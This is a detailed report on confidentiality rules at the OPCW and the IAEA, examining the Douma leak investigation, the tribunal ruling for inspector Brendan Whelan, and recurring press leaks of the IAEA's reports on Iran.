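# Confidentiality Breaches and Leaks at the OPCW and the IAEA

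## What inspectors must keep secret and what counts as a breach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) send inspectors into laboratories, military sites and private factories to check that states are keeping their treaty commitments. Governments and companies admit the inspectors on the understanding that what they learn will be shared only with people the treaties allow. How well the two agencies have kept that promise matters to states with military secrets, to firms with commercial ones, and to AI companies, which may one day be asked to admit international inspectors. The promise is more specific than people often assume, and some well-known incidents are disputes about whether anyone broke a rule at all.

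The IAEA, based in Vienna, verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its system of declarations, inspections and monitoring is called safeguards. The staff, or Secretariat, work under a Director General, who answers to a Board of Governors made up of member states. The IAEA Statute also requires the agency to report every year to the UN General Assembly and to notify the Security Council of questions that fall to the Council. Inspectors see the designs of nuclear plants and how much nuclear material they hold. In states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that widens the agency's access, inspectors also learn about nuclear research, exports of specialised equipment and the workshops that make parts such as centrifuge rotor tubes.

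The OPCW, in The Hague, verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Secretariat, also under a Director-General, reports to an Executive Council and to the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has a seat. Much of its work takes place in chemical plants that have never had anything to do with weapons. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017) lists what inspectors may come across there: process flow diagrams, site plans and photographs, the operating parameters of a process, and a list of customers with the quantity sold to each. Most of this information would be commercially valuable to a competitor.

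### The IAEA's rules

The oldest rule, Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute, bars the Director General and the staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their duties, "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency". The proviso is necessary because inspectors have to report what they find.

Each state's safeguards agreement adds a duty on the agency as a whole. Paragraph 5 of the model text, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, commits the agency to "take every precaution" to keep companies' secrets, and anything else it learns in confidence, from getting out. This is a demanding standard of care, but an agency that took every precaution and still lost a document to a burglar would have met it. An older set of safeguards rules, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, also puts the duty on individual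 staff, who may share a commercial secret only with the Director General and colleagues he authorises to know it.

Iran's safeguards agreement spells out the general duty. Iran quotes it in a letter now public as the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, but it may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for safeguards work, though only as much as the job requires. The Board may also publish summaries about nuclear material if the states directly concerned agree.

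By the mid-1990s many states found this too weak. The discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme in 1991 had led the agency to ask for access to many more places, and states wanted firmer protection in return. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs the bargaining from the committee's records. Japan pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had an annex on confidentiality, while the draft protocol only promised a "stringent regime". Spain wanted the text to spell out the agency's responsibility if it failed to keep a secret. Germany proposed that every member state treat a breach by an agency employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws, and South Korea asked for an independent commission to oversee the rules. Brazil raised the problem of inspectors who disclose secrets after leaving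 the agency, when they would be hard to prosecute. The Secretariat accepted that the protocol needed a clear legal duty but wanted to keep the practical measures out of it, because they would need constant updating.

The finished protocol gave the Secretariat most of what it wanted. Article 15 obliges the agency to maintain a stringent regime with principles for handling information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches or alleged breaches. The Board approves the regime and periodically reviews it. The article does not define a breach, and Rosenthal and colleagues read it as leaving the Secretariat and the Board to decide who should do what after one occurs.

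Two Board papers from 1997 set out the IAEA's confidentiality regime. The Secretariat submitted GOV/2897 in February. The Board endorsed it in general terms in March but asked for a supplement, which followed in November as GOV/2959. According to Iran's summary of the papers, a state may ask the agency to classify a document as "safeguards confidential", and the agency may not then declassify it without that state's consent. Iran also describes an exit declaration, in which departing staff affirm that they hold no such documents. Iran has a grievance and reads the rules more strictly than the Secretariat applies them, but on classification it cites paragraph numbers that any other member state could check.

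Regulation 1.06 in the IAEA's *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) is the rule that most constrains individual inspectors. Staff may not tell any person or government non-public information they know through their position, unless their duties call for it or the Director General authorises it. They may not use such information for private advantage, and they need written approval to publish anything based on it. The regulation also binds former staff, with no time limit: "These obligations shall not cease upon separation from the Secretariat." The 2002 edition, which Iran quotes, has the same wording.

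### The OPCW's rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention itself contains secrecy rules, in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex). The annex first limits the information that OPCW inspectors may collect. They may ask only for what their mandate requires, and they may not record things they happen to see that have no bearing on compliance. The host state can point out equipment or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one plant can be kept locked up there.

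The IAEA has a comparable measure called managed access, which lets a state shield commercially sensitive information during visits under the Additional Protocol. Rosenthal and colleagues found it clear from the record that the state decides what is commercially sensitive and the agency decides which activities it still needs to carry out. These limits may matter more to a company than any penalty, because inspectors cannot leak information they have not seen.

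Under the OPCW Secretariat's need-to-know rule, people may see protected information only if their duties require it. Each post has a written description of the confidential information that its holder may see. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see information about activities on its territory. Every employee also signs a secrecy agreement that covers the period of employment and the five years after it. The duty of secrecy outlasts this agreement, because the OPCW annex separately forbids disclosure "even after termination of their functions" and sets no end date.

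Confidential information carries one of three grades, which the OPCW policy separates by the harm that disclosure would do.

| Grade | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudice to the Convention, or to the interests of a state, firm or person | General reports on verification; routine confidential correspondence |
| Protected | Possible substantial damage to the same interests | Inspection reports; agreements on how to inspect a given plant; unpublished information about production processes |
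| Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis; process flow diagrams; customer lists |

A state chooses the grade for the information it supplies, and the Director-General sets a provisional one if the state omits it. Sensitive material unrelated to the Convention that an inspector picks up by accident is treated as at least Highly Protected unless the state specifies otherwise. The grades govern how carefully people handle a document, but even a Highly Protected marking does not stop member states from routinely receiving one another's declarations, as the Convention entitles them to. A company whose data goes into its government's declaration therefore relies on other governments, as well as the inspectors, to protect it.

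Under the policy, a breach "includes any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information", whatever the intention or consequences. An inspector who describes a plant's process to his wife has committed one, even if no harm results. A second category, violation of the obligation to protect information, covers people who ignore the handling rules and so create a clear risk of disclosure, whether or not any information gets out. The policy's drafters conceded that the two categories overlap considerably, so for simplicity this report calls both breaches.

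### From allegation to sanction

The OPCW has a fairly detailed procedure for handling suspected confidentiality breaches, which it followed when documents leaked from its inquiry into a suspected chemical attack at Douma, Syria.

1. A state party alleges a breach, preferably in writing and with evidence, and the Director-General must then investigate. Without an allegation from a state he must still act once he has facts that support a reasonable belief that someone has violated the rules. A company cannot set off the automatic duty. It has to persuade its government to complain, or persuade the Director-General that its evidence is good enough.

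2. The Director-General makes a preliminary review to see whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence that, if true, it could lead a reasonable person to find a violation. If there is none he may close the matter. If there is one and it affects a state's interests, he informs the Executive Council that an investigation is under way.

3. Investigators gather documents, interview staff in confidence and consult the states concerned, along with any industry representatives whom those states nominate. In the meantime the Director-General can cut a suspect's access to information, stop their pay or suspend them. If three months pass without a result, he should send the parties a progress report that explains the delay.

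4. The Director-General writes a report in two versions. The full one goes to those directly involved, including the accused. A version without the confidential details is available to other member states on request, and a summary goes into his annual report to the Conference. If he finds a breach, he should say how severe it was, considering whether it was deliberate, what damage it did or could have done, and whether anyone profited. If he finds none, the report should exonerate the accused.

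5. Sanctions follow. Serving staff face disciplinary measures under the staff rules and can appeal. For former staff the choice is narrower: a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, or the loss of financial entitlements such as those in its provident fund.

The Director-General personally directs the investigation, although he may delegate the day-to-day work to a senior official. This is a weakness because the head of an organisation is not the ideal person to judge a breach that embarrasses it.

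None of these sanctions is a criminal penalty, because officials of both agencies are immune from prosecution for what they do in office. The OPCW Director-General may waive immunity for current or former staff, but only if the breach was serious and caused damage, and he has established who was responsible. A state can then prosecute only if it has jurisdiction and an applicable law. Under the OPCW policy, states should take legal action "to the extent possible", but the content of national law is left to them. Under Regulation 1.10 of the IAEA staff regulations, the Director General decides whether to waive immunity, consulting the Board where appropriate. If the Director General is under suspicion, the Board decides.

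An injured party also cannot expect the OPCW to pay, because under its annex the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. The IAEA's position is a little more open. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Secretariat told negotiators in 1996 that if the agency broke its obligations, the matter would be settled under international law. A state could use that statement to support a claim. A private company is not a party to the safeguards agreement, so it would need its government to take up the case.

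The OPCW has one body outside the Director-General's control, the Confidentiality Commission. According to the OPCW, it has 20 seats, and its members serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms. It can act when a dispute over a breach involves both a member state and the organisation, when the Conference refers a dispute to it, or when two states choose it to hear their dispute. In practice, a case is most likely to reach the Commission because a state that asked for an investigation rejects the result and asks the Commission to convene. The Director-General can also ask it to convene if his own inquiry stalls.

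Under the OPCW policy, the Confidentiality Commission first tries to mediate a dispute. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can give a binding ruling only where two states have agreed to arbitration beforehand. It must report to the Conference every year on the disputes it has handled, so outsiders can at least count them. The IAEA has no such body, and in 2021 Iran asked it to consider creating one on the OPCW's model.

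### Four ways out

Protected information can leave an agency through a staff member, a member state that received it lawfully, an outside thief, or lawful publication. The rules fit some of these routes much better than others, as a few invented cases show.

In a first hypothetical case, an OPCW inspector retires and two years later tells a consulting client the operating temperature of a rival's reactor. This is a leak, because the inspector had authorised access and the client had none. It is also clearly a breach, made more serious by the advantage the client gains. The inspector's secrecy agreement is still in force, and the Director-General can take action against his provident fund entitlements. If he had waited six years, the agreement would have lapsed, but the annex would still forbid the disclosure. An IAEA inspector who did the same would violate Regulation 1.06 no matter when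 he disclosed the information.

If the IAEA circulates a restricted report on a country's enrichment plant to member states and a diplomat forwards it to a journalist, the diplomat has leaked it. It is much less clear whether the agency has committed a breach, because it was entitled to inform the Board, and its staff regulations do not apply to a diplomat working for his own government. The OPCW's rules address this case more directly. Member states must protect the information they receive, and the organisation can attribute a breach to a state that fails to do so. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no violation of the IAEA's duty under paragraph 5, yet Iran had been complaining since 2005 that Western media obtained the Director General's reports before the Board met. Both can be true if the agency's duty does not extend to leaks by member states.

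Third, a thief copies an inspection plan from an OPCW laptop in a hotel room. He had no authorised access, so this is theft. If the inspector had left the laptop unattended against the handling rules, the inspector created a clear risk of disclosure and so committed a breach. If the inspector had followed every rule, it is hard to say that anyone in the organisation disclosed anything. The policy seems to allow for this, because the Director-General's annual report should cover "any reported loss of confidential information" under one item and breaches by staff under another. The report could therefore record a loss in a year with no staff breaches.

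A government may agree to the release of an inspection report on a private plant to show how open it is, even if the company objects because the report describes its process. Under the OPCW annex, the organisation may release any information with the express consent of the state to which it refers, so there is no breach, however much the company loses. The company must rely on its own national law and its influence with its government for protection. The IAEA can also publish information, but has done so sparingly. McIntosh and Burr, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, report that the agency's transparency policy was secret for 19 years, and that researchers can read some documents in American and British archives that remain closed in Vienna.

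How information gets out also affects how much anyone can prove. An official investigation can question staff who have a duty to answer, so its findings of fact deserve the most weight, even allowing for the interests of whoever runs it. When a newspaper quotes an unreleased agency report, the report has certainly leaked, but the source is usually unclear because officials and diplomats from many countries had copies. A government that accuses inspectors of passing on its secrets knows what it told them, but it tends to have a quarrel with the agency, and a foreign intelligence service could have learned the same facts elsewhere. In hacking cases, the public mostly depends on what prosecutors and intelligence agencies choose to reveal. An absence of reported breaches, as in industry inspections, is the hardest evidence to interpret, because the inspectors may have kept the secrets or a company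 may have chosen not to publicize a breach.

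## The investigation and tribunal ruling over the leaked Douma documents

The most fully documented breach at either agency arose from a dispute among OPCW staff about a suspected chemical attack in Syria. In 2020 the OPCW announced that two former inspectors had broken its confidentiality rules. Its investigators could not establish who had given the best-known document to the website that published it. An international tribunal later set aside the sanction on one of the men because the OPCW had denied him due process.

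### The attack, the reports and the leaks

On 7 April 2018, more than 40 people died in an apparent gas attack in Douma, a rebel-held city on the outskirts of Damascus, as the Syrian army closed in. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian government targets. Syria and its ally Russia denied that government forces had used chemical weapons and said someone had staged the attack, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

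The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reached the site two weeks later. Its job was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but it had no authority to decide who was responsible. Much of the later argument concerned two yellow gas cylinders. One lay on a rooftop balcony with its front end in a hole in the floor, and the other lay on a bed in a room with a hole in its roof. An engineering opinion about how they got there was in effect an opinion about who was responsible. If the cylinders had fallen from the air, the Syrian government was the obvious suspect, since the rebels had no aircraft, but if someone had carried them there, the scene was a fake.

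Brendan Whelan, an Irish chemist who spent more than 16 years at the OPCW, was the main author of the mission's first draft report. He worked from the OPCW's command post in Damascus because he had not done the training for field deployment. He also served as the mission's confidentiality officer, according to *Alex the Whistleblower*, an account critical of him on the Middle East website al-bab. Ian Henderson, one of the OPCW's earliest inspection team leaders, was a liaison officer at the same post and helped measure and process the cylinders.

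The mission published a short interim report on 6 July 2018. It had found no evidence of nerve agents, but laboratories had detected various chlorinated chemicals in samples from the two buildings. Whelan's contract expired at the end of August, and the final report followed on 1 March 2019. The OPCW (2019) later restated the mission's conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was likely molecular chlorine (chlorine gas).

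Around 13 May 2019, a 15-page engineering assessment by Henderson appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media. This group, convened by the former journalism professor Piers Robinson, disputed the Syrian government's responsibility for chemical attacks. Henderson argued that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Two days later, the OPCW suspended him and had him escorted from its headquarters, shortly before his contract was due to end.

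That October, a former member of the mission using the name "Alex" told an invited panel in Brussels that managers had manipulated the evidence to reach a predetermined conclusion. The Courage Foundation, which has close links to WikiLeaks, organised the meeting. According to al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*, WikiLeaks then published an internal email on 23 November and five more documents on 14 December, and the total soon reached ten. They included two drafts of the interim report, emails among the investigators and the minutes of a meeting with toxicologists. Someone had blanked out the name of Whelan, whom al-bab identifies as Alex, throughout the documents but had often left his colleagues' names legible.

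### The OPCW's inquiry

Fernando Arias became Director-General in July 2018, after the interim report. In the OPCW's *Remarks of the Director-General at the Briefing for States Parties* (2019), he said he had first received a sign in March 2019 that an internal document might have left the Secretariat. When more evidence appeared, he authorised an investigation. He put his deputy in charge, with two external investigators to assist (OPCW, 2020).

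The OPCW's six-page *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) sets out the results and refers to the men as Inspector A and Inspector B. Between July 2019 and February 2020, the investigators interviewed 29 people, including current and former staff and some outsiders. They recorded the formal interviews when witnesses agreed, searched email records, and forensically analysed a USB drive that Henderson had given to two university professors.

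Neither man gave evidence. Henderson did not reply when the OPCW offered to pay for him to come to The Hague and comment on the draft report. Whelan set conditions that the OPCW considered incompatible with its procedures. According to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right*, when he was asked for an interview, he responded with questions and demands about procedure and the scope of the investigation.

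According to the findings, Henderson contacted companies without permission in July 2018 about an engineering study of the cylinders, and the leader of the Fact-Finding Mission told him to stop approaching outsiders. In August he engaged the professors anyway, and misled them into thinking the OPCW was officially employing them. A month later he obtained written authorisation from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's instruction. He assured the official that he would give the university only open-source material, but the USB drive held documents and images that were then classified as Highly Protected, the OPCW's top grade. He and the professors exchanged drafts through his personal Gmail account. He also showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know its contents.

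Investigators examined the drive to determine whether it held Highly Protected files, so these findings do not depend on anyone's view of what happened in Douma. The written authorisation complicates the case a little. According to al-bab, the OPCW paid for the university work, so at least part of the organisation treated the study as legitimate at the time.

Henderson's standing was also disputed. The OPCW described his role as minor and said he had never been a member of the mission. The Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW's *Note Verbal* (2020) replied that the Secretariat had sent Syria a list in April 2018 that named him as part of the team that would visit a warehouse in Douma. The Secretariat answered that it had found breaches by both men, although only Whelan had belonged to the mission. That answer is sufficient for the purpose of the confidentiality rules,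 because they bind all staff.

The case against Whelan is weaker. The investigators found that after he left the OPCW he kept approaching its staff to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma, and that some of them had no need to know it. They did not publish the number of conversations or what he disclosed. They also found that he knew about Henderson's assessment before it appeared online, although Henderson finished it more than five months after Whelan left. A month before the leak, Whelan had referred a staff member to an article on the website that later published the assessment. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not establish that he sent the assessment to the website.

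The OPCW found an "insufficient evidential basis" to conclude that either man had passed the assessment to the website. Henderson had told officials that he was surprised by the publication and happy that his information was finally public, but he refused to name the people he had shown the assessment to. Besides the seven or more colleagues, the professors had received several drafts, the Fact-Finding Mission kept a copy, and Henderson had submitted another to a different OPCW team. Any of these people could have leaked it or given it to someone who did.

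The warning that Arias received in March and a Russian letter of 26 April 2019 hint that copies of the engineering assessment were outside the OPCW well before May. The letter made points about the cylinders that, according to al-bab, were remarkably similar to Henderson's. Russian experts could have reached them independently from photographs, and even if Russia had the assessment, that would not show who supplied it or whether the website that published it had the same source. The leak of the assessment therefore remains unsolved. The inquiry also covered only part of the affair, and its published report does not mention WikiLeaks, although the ten documents had appeared there before the investigators finished.

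The OPCW judged the breaches serious, partly because they were deliberate and partly because people had used Henderson's assessment "to call into question the Organisation's competence and credibility". The policy allows damage to be considered, but measuring it this way makes a leak more serious the more it embarrasses the agency, whether or not the embarrassment is deserved. When Syria asked why the inquiry had not addressed the substance of the documents, the Secretariat replied that this was outside the inquiry's scope. Yet when Arias presented the results in February 2020, he told member states that the two inspectors' conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong", according to al-bab. He may have been right, but the inquiry was not designed to show this.

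### Who was right about Douma

The dissenters claimed that the OPCW had ignored Henderson's engineering assessment, left out expert advice on the victims' symptoms and doctored a draft report. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

Arias gave two replies about Henderson's engineering document in May 2019. He said that it pointed towards a culprit, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate, so he had told Henderson to submit it to the Investigation and Identification Team. Member states had called for this new unit in June 2018 to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Arias also said that the mission had considered the information anyway, and that three outside experts, working independently, had all reached the conclusions in the final report. The two replies are somewhat at odds, because the mission had commissioned those experts to study the same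 holes and cylinders. Syria asked for the experts' reports with the names removed. The Secretariat did not address that request in its answer, and the reports were still unpublished in January 2023, so outsiders could not compare them with Henderson's.

By then the Investigation and Identification Team had completed its own investigation (OPCW, 2023). The team had Henderson's assessment. It hired a ballistics specialist and a missile trajectory specialist, neither of whom had worked on Douma before, and commissioned tests in which a replica cylinder fell onto a replica concrete roof from 16 metres, the height of the tallest neighbouring building above the bedroom roof. The cylinder did not break through. Computer simulations suggested that it would have needed to hit the roof at 50 metres per second or more, which a fall from that height could not produce. The team also considered manual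 placement and found it inconsistent with the damage to both cylinders. Its chemist thought that anyone faking the scene with bleach would have found it extremely hard to reproduce the pattern of chemical residues across both buildings.

The team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could name. "Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for international fact-finding commissions and is lower than that for a criminal conviction. Syria refused access to the sites, so the team relied on material that others had collected, along with 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. The dissenters' supporters were not persuaded, and Robinson's *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack* calls the 2023 report another attempt at a cover-up.

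The complaint about expert advice is harder for the OPCW to dismiss. On 6 June 2018 Whelan and three colleagues met a group of German military toxicologists, mainly to ask whether exhuming bodies would yield any evidence. The toxicologists advised that it would not, then looked at photographs and videos of the victims. According to Whelan's minutes, they found "no correlation between symptoms and chlorine exposure" and raised the possibility that the incident was a propaganda exercise. Marc-Michael Blum, the head of the OPCW laboratory, also attended. He thought the draft minutes gave too much weight to the propaganda theory, since the experts had seen only open-source images, but he too wrote that the circumstances of death did not match chlorine.

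The final report described later, inconclusive consultations with five toxicologists but left out the June meeting. Maté, a journalist at The Grayzone who has championed the dissenters for years, regards the omission as censorship. He quotes the OPCW's submission in Whelan's tribunal case, which acknowledges that the toxicology information "was not included in the Final Report". Al-bab suggests that the OPCW saw the meeting as an informal discussion about exhumations, not a full consultation on the cause of death. Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 1* (2020), a critique by an investigative outlet, argued that the experts' reported view was inconsistent with the known effects of inhaling chlorine.

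Even if the later advice was better, the mission could have mentioned the June meeting in a sentence and explained why it gave more weight to other experts. The 2023 investigators consulted a different toxicologist, who judged the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed witnesses' accounts and did not address the foam visible on victims' faces in the videos. The 2023 report therefore addresses Henderson's objections more fully than those of the Germans.

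The claim that the draft was doctored is weaker. Whelan's draft ran to 116 pages and the published interim report to 26, but annexes account for most of the difference. Without them, the counts are 30 and 11. Al-bab compared the texts and found that much of the missing material reappeared in the final report, either intact or revised after further work. One passage, on how gas might have spread down a stairwell, disappeared for no obvious reason.

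Whelan had protested the managers' shortened version in an email of 22 June 2018 to the Director-General's chief of cabinet. He wrote that selective omissions had introduced "an unintended bias", and he objected to several phrases, including one that called the cylinders the "likely" source of the chemical. After he objected, the managers did not publish that version, and the final report called the cylinders a "possible" source. According to the OPCW inquiry, Whelan confirmed in writing that he agreed with the interim report as released. Maté describes the same episode as an attempt to rush out a bogus report, which Whelan stopped at the last minute.

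The emails do show strain within the team. When colleagues objected to the removal of a detail about how small the traces of chlorinated chemicals were, the team leader replied that he could make decisions unilaterally. Another member described the problem as "a political wordsmithing situation, not purely technical". But Alex or his intermediaries exaggerated the draft's contents by reporting that it had described Douma as "a non chemical-related event". The draft listed such an event as one of two possible explanations and said there was too little evidence to choose between them.

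On the present evidence, the 2023 report is the best available account of the attack. It draws on far more material than either dissenter had, and the investigators tested the staging theory directly. Rebels ousted the previous Syrian government in 2024, and the current government does not dispute that the previous government's forces used chemical weapons. Its ambassador has spoken of the Syrian people's suffering from these weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. None of this settles whether the OPCW treated its dissenting staff properly.

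### The tribunal's ruling

The OPCW censured Whelan in 2020 and barred him for life from working there. He could not take the matter to the Confidentiality Commission, which hears disputes involving member states, so he went to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The tribunal hears employment cases from many international bodies. It ruled in his favour in late 2025, but the ruling drew little attention until he published an article about the case in April 2026.

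This account relies on published descriptions from both sides, not on the text of the judgment. Whelan (2026) wrote about his own case, Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated* is sympathetic to him, and al-bab is not. All three agree that the tribunal set aside the sanction. According to Almassian, it overturned disciplinary decisions from 2020 and 2022 after finding that the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges and had denied him due process before punishing him. It awarded him €20,000 in moral damages, which compensate for personal injury rather than lost earnings, and €2,000 in costs. He had initially sought €350,000.

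Whelan's account suggests how the charges may have become unclear. He writes that in August 2019 the OPCW notified him that he was a suspect in the leak of the engineering assessment. Six months later the investigators found insufficient evidence that he had leaked it to the website, but found him in breach for discussing Highly Protected information with staff. He may therefore have prepared to answer the first accusation without having a chance to answer the second. The published accounts do not make clear whether this was the defect the tribunal had in mind. It does make his questions about the scope of the inquiry, which the OPCW treated as a refusal to cooperate, seem more reasonable.

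The tribunal removed the sanction against Whelan because the OPCW had reached it unfairly. A fair procedure might or might not have led to the same finding, and the accounts do not show that the judges found he had obeyed the confidentiality rules. The tribunal also did not decide what happened in Douma, which Almassian concedes even as he calls the result a vindication. The accounts mention no similar challenge by Henderson, so the findings against him apparently stand. According to al-bab, the tribunal also seems to have called for the withdrawal of the investigation report, which was still on the OPCW's website some months after the ruling.

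Whelan argues that the OPCW confirmed the dissenters' core allegations in its submissions, including that it withheld critical evidence and refused to engage with inspectors who raised concerns. The submissions matter as evidence, particularly on the missing toxicology, but they are one party's statements in a lawsuit, not findings by the judges. An admission that the final report omitted something also does not establish why it was omitted.

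### Whistleblowers and the secrecy rules

Arias told member states in February 2020 that "Inspectors A and B are not whistleblowers." He described them as people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Their supporters routinely call them whistleblowers. The label matters because rules that protect whistleblowers generally cover people who report wrongdoing in good faith, and often expect them to try internal channels first.

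By his own account, Whelan wrote to Arias in March 2019 about the missing toxicology and received no acknowledgement. In April he asked a senior director to help arrange a private meeting and offered to fly to the Netherlands. He was told that he could write again and that the chief of cabinet might then consider a meeting, depending on what the letter contained. The chief of cabinet had represented France at the OPCW when France took part in the air strikes on Syria, which Whelan saw as a conflict of interest. Arias replied on 7 June but, according to Whelan, reminded him of his secrecy agreement and did not address the substance of his concerns.

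In August Whelan emailed two of the colleagues who had met the German toxicologists and urged them to raise the matter with Arias. They forwarded the message to the chief of cabinet, who replied, "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person." Whelan received notice that he was a suspect on the same day as this reply. He learned of the reply only when the OPCW submitted it to the tribunal. The OPCW later cited his approach to colleagues that month as an attempt to recruit them to a campaign against the final report.

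His letters to Arias also became part of the case against him. According to Maté, the OPCW complained to the tribunal that they contained toxicology information classified as Highly Protected. Arias surely had a need to know about a complaint concerning his own organisation's report, so any breach presumably lay in how a former employee had kept and sent the information. Such a rule about handling documents, even if reasonable, can make a written complaint to the head of the agency a disciplinary offence.

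Henderson fits the description of a whistleblower less well. He had a serious technical disagreement, and Arias did arrange for another OPCW team to receive his assessment. But the inquiry found that he had deceived the professors and a senior official to produce it, and he had handed over Highly Protected files months before there was a final report to object to. Holding his view of the cylinders in good faith would not excuse this conduct.

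The OPCW told Syria that staff may share confidential information with outsiders only with the Director-General's express authorisation and with proper protection. It contrasted Henderson's Gmail account with the controls it had placed on its own three experts, which is a fair contrast on security grounds. But the authorisation rule did put Henderson in a difficult position, because an inspector who doubts the agency's conclusion needs the agency's permission to have anyone outside check it, and going ahead without permission is a breach however good the motive.

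Politics probably made the dispute worse. Consortium News' *OPCW Execs Praised Whistleblower & Criticized Syria Cover-up, Leaks Reveal* (2020), a partisan article based on leaked emails, describes OPCW executives who privately supported Whelan, including one who feared that speaking up would help the "Russian narrative". In late 2019, only Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela, Belarus and Nicaragua backed Syria's proposal for an open debate among member states about Douma. A closed hearing before independent experts with access to the protected files might have tested the inspectors' objections without anyone having to publish them.

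The OPCW responded by announcing compulsory confidentiality training for the whole Secretariat, with an annual declaration by each employee. It also began comparing its confidentiality policy with the rules of six other international organisations and reviewing its code of conduct, intending to add further duties to protect information. These are sensible responses to a USB drive full of Highly Protected files, but none of the announced measures gave staff a new way to challenge a report internally.

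The leaks exposed drafts, internal emails, expert advice and the names of several officials from an investigation into a wartime attack. Neither side's accounts report the exposure of a company's process or customer list. Both inspectors acted out of conviction in a case of great political importance, and a routine visit to a chemical plant is unlikely to lead an inspector to do the same. The way the files left the building is more worrying for a company, because a plant's process diagrams would have fitted on the same drive. The OPCW apparently discovered what was on the drive only through the inquiry that followed the online leak. If the assessment had never appeared on a website, the professors might have kept Highly Protected files without the OPCW finding out.

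## Press leaks of IAEA reports on Iran

News agencies regularly quote the IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran while describing them as confidential. Journalists obtain the reports so often, and so many people have lawful access to them, that there is rarely an obvious suspect. After the Douma leaks, by contrast, the OPCW had two suspects and a USB drive to examine. Iran has complained about leaks of the IAEA reports for two decades and holds the agency responsible, while Russia has blamed other member states.

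### How one report reached the press

The Director General reports on Iran before each quarterly meeting of the Board. He draws on what inspectors have seen and on the agency's correspondence with Tehran, which he sometimes quotes. In June 2026, for example, he quoted a letter in which Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under continuing threats (IAEA, 2026). Iran regards these letters as confidential, so anyone who leaks a report also leaks some diplomatic correspondence.

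The Secretariat posts the finished report on GovAtom, a website where officials from member states have accounts. Some reports also go to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026, para. 1) is addressed to the Board and, "in parallel", to the Council. By the time a journalist sees a report, officials in Vienna, New York and many national capitals may have read it.

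The November 2026 report leaked in less than a day. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA circulated it to member states on Friday 13 November. Newsday's copy of that story is time-stamped 10:13 UTC, or 11:13 a.m. in Vienna. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted the report the same day. Neither news agency gave the time the Secretariat posted the report, so the exact interval is unknown.

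According to a confidential IAEA report shown to the Associated Press, the agency did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether the plant held nuclear material. Iran had refused to discuss further inspections while the United States threatened to attack. The Associated Press also reported, from the same document, that Iran had written to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and had insisted that such information must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited".

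The Board took up Iran six days later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told members that the only inspections in the past quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. This had already been in the news on 13 November.

A report stays restricted until the Board agrees to release it, and members can start that step by requesting its release. At the June 2026 meeting, France, Germany, Britain and the United States ended their joint statement of 10 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), by asking the Board to make that month's two reports public. In September, Farrey (2026) quoted the latest report to the Board on behalf of the same governments in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, and Britain put the speech online. Governments therefore discuss the contents of these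 reports in public while the Board is still dealing with them.

### How regular the leaks are

The November report was typical. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) are Associated Press stories about earlier reports. An Associated Press reporter saw each document on the day the IAEA issued it. Reuters saw both reports that the IAEA issued on one day in June, according to The Korea Times (2026).

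| Date of report | First press account | Official release |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Same day (PBS) | Text now online; release date unclear |
| 27 February 2026 | Same day (Associated Press) | Text now online; release date unclear |
| 4 June 2026 | Same day (ABC News) | Four governments asked for release on 10 June; text now online |
| 13 November 2026 | Same day (Associated Press) | Unconfirmed |

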